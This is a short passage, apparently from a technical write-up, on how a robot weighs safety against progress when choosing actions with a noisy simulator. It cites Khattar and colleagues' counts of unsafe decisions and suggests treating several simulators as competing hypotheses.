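Keeping that weight would prevent only some unsafe choices. With equal weights, the robot sometimes accepts a violation that the simulator predicts, because the progress score outweighs it. A soft minimum with a low θ would discourage this. In other cases the simulator predicts no violation, but one occurs anyway. Khattar and colleagues examined these cases by excluding every action that the noisy simulator predicted to be unsafe. The number of decisions that still led to an unsafe action rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75. (Part of the increase may come from 268 decisions that the count for 5 candidates omits, because no candidate looked safe.)

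A soft minimum over the safety and progress scores cannot detect these mistakes, because both scores come from the same faulty prediction. Treating different simulators as the hypotheses would be more useful. An action that looks safe when the arm responds weakly but hits someone's hand when the arm responds strongly would then score low. Khattar and colleagues built both simulators but tested each one separately.
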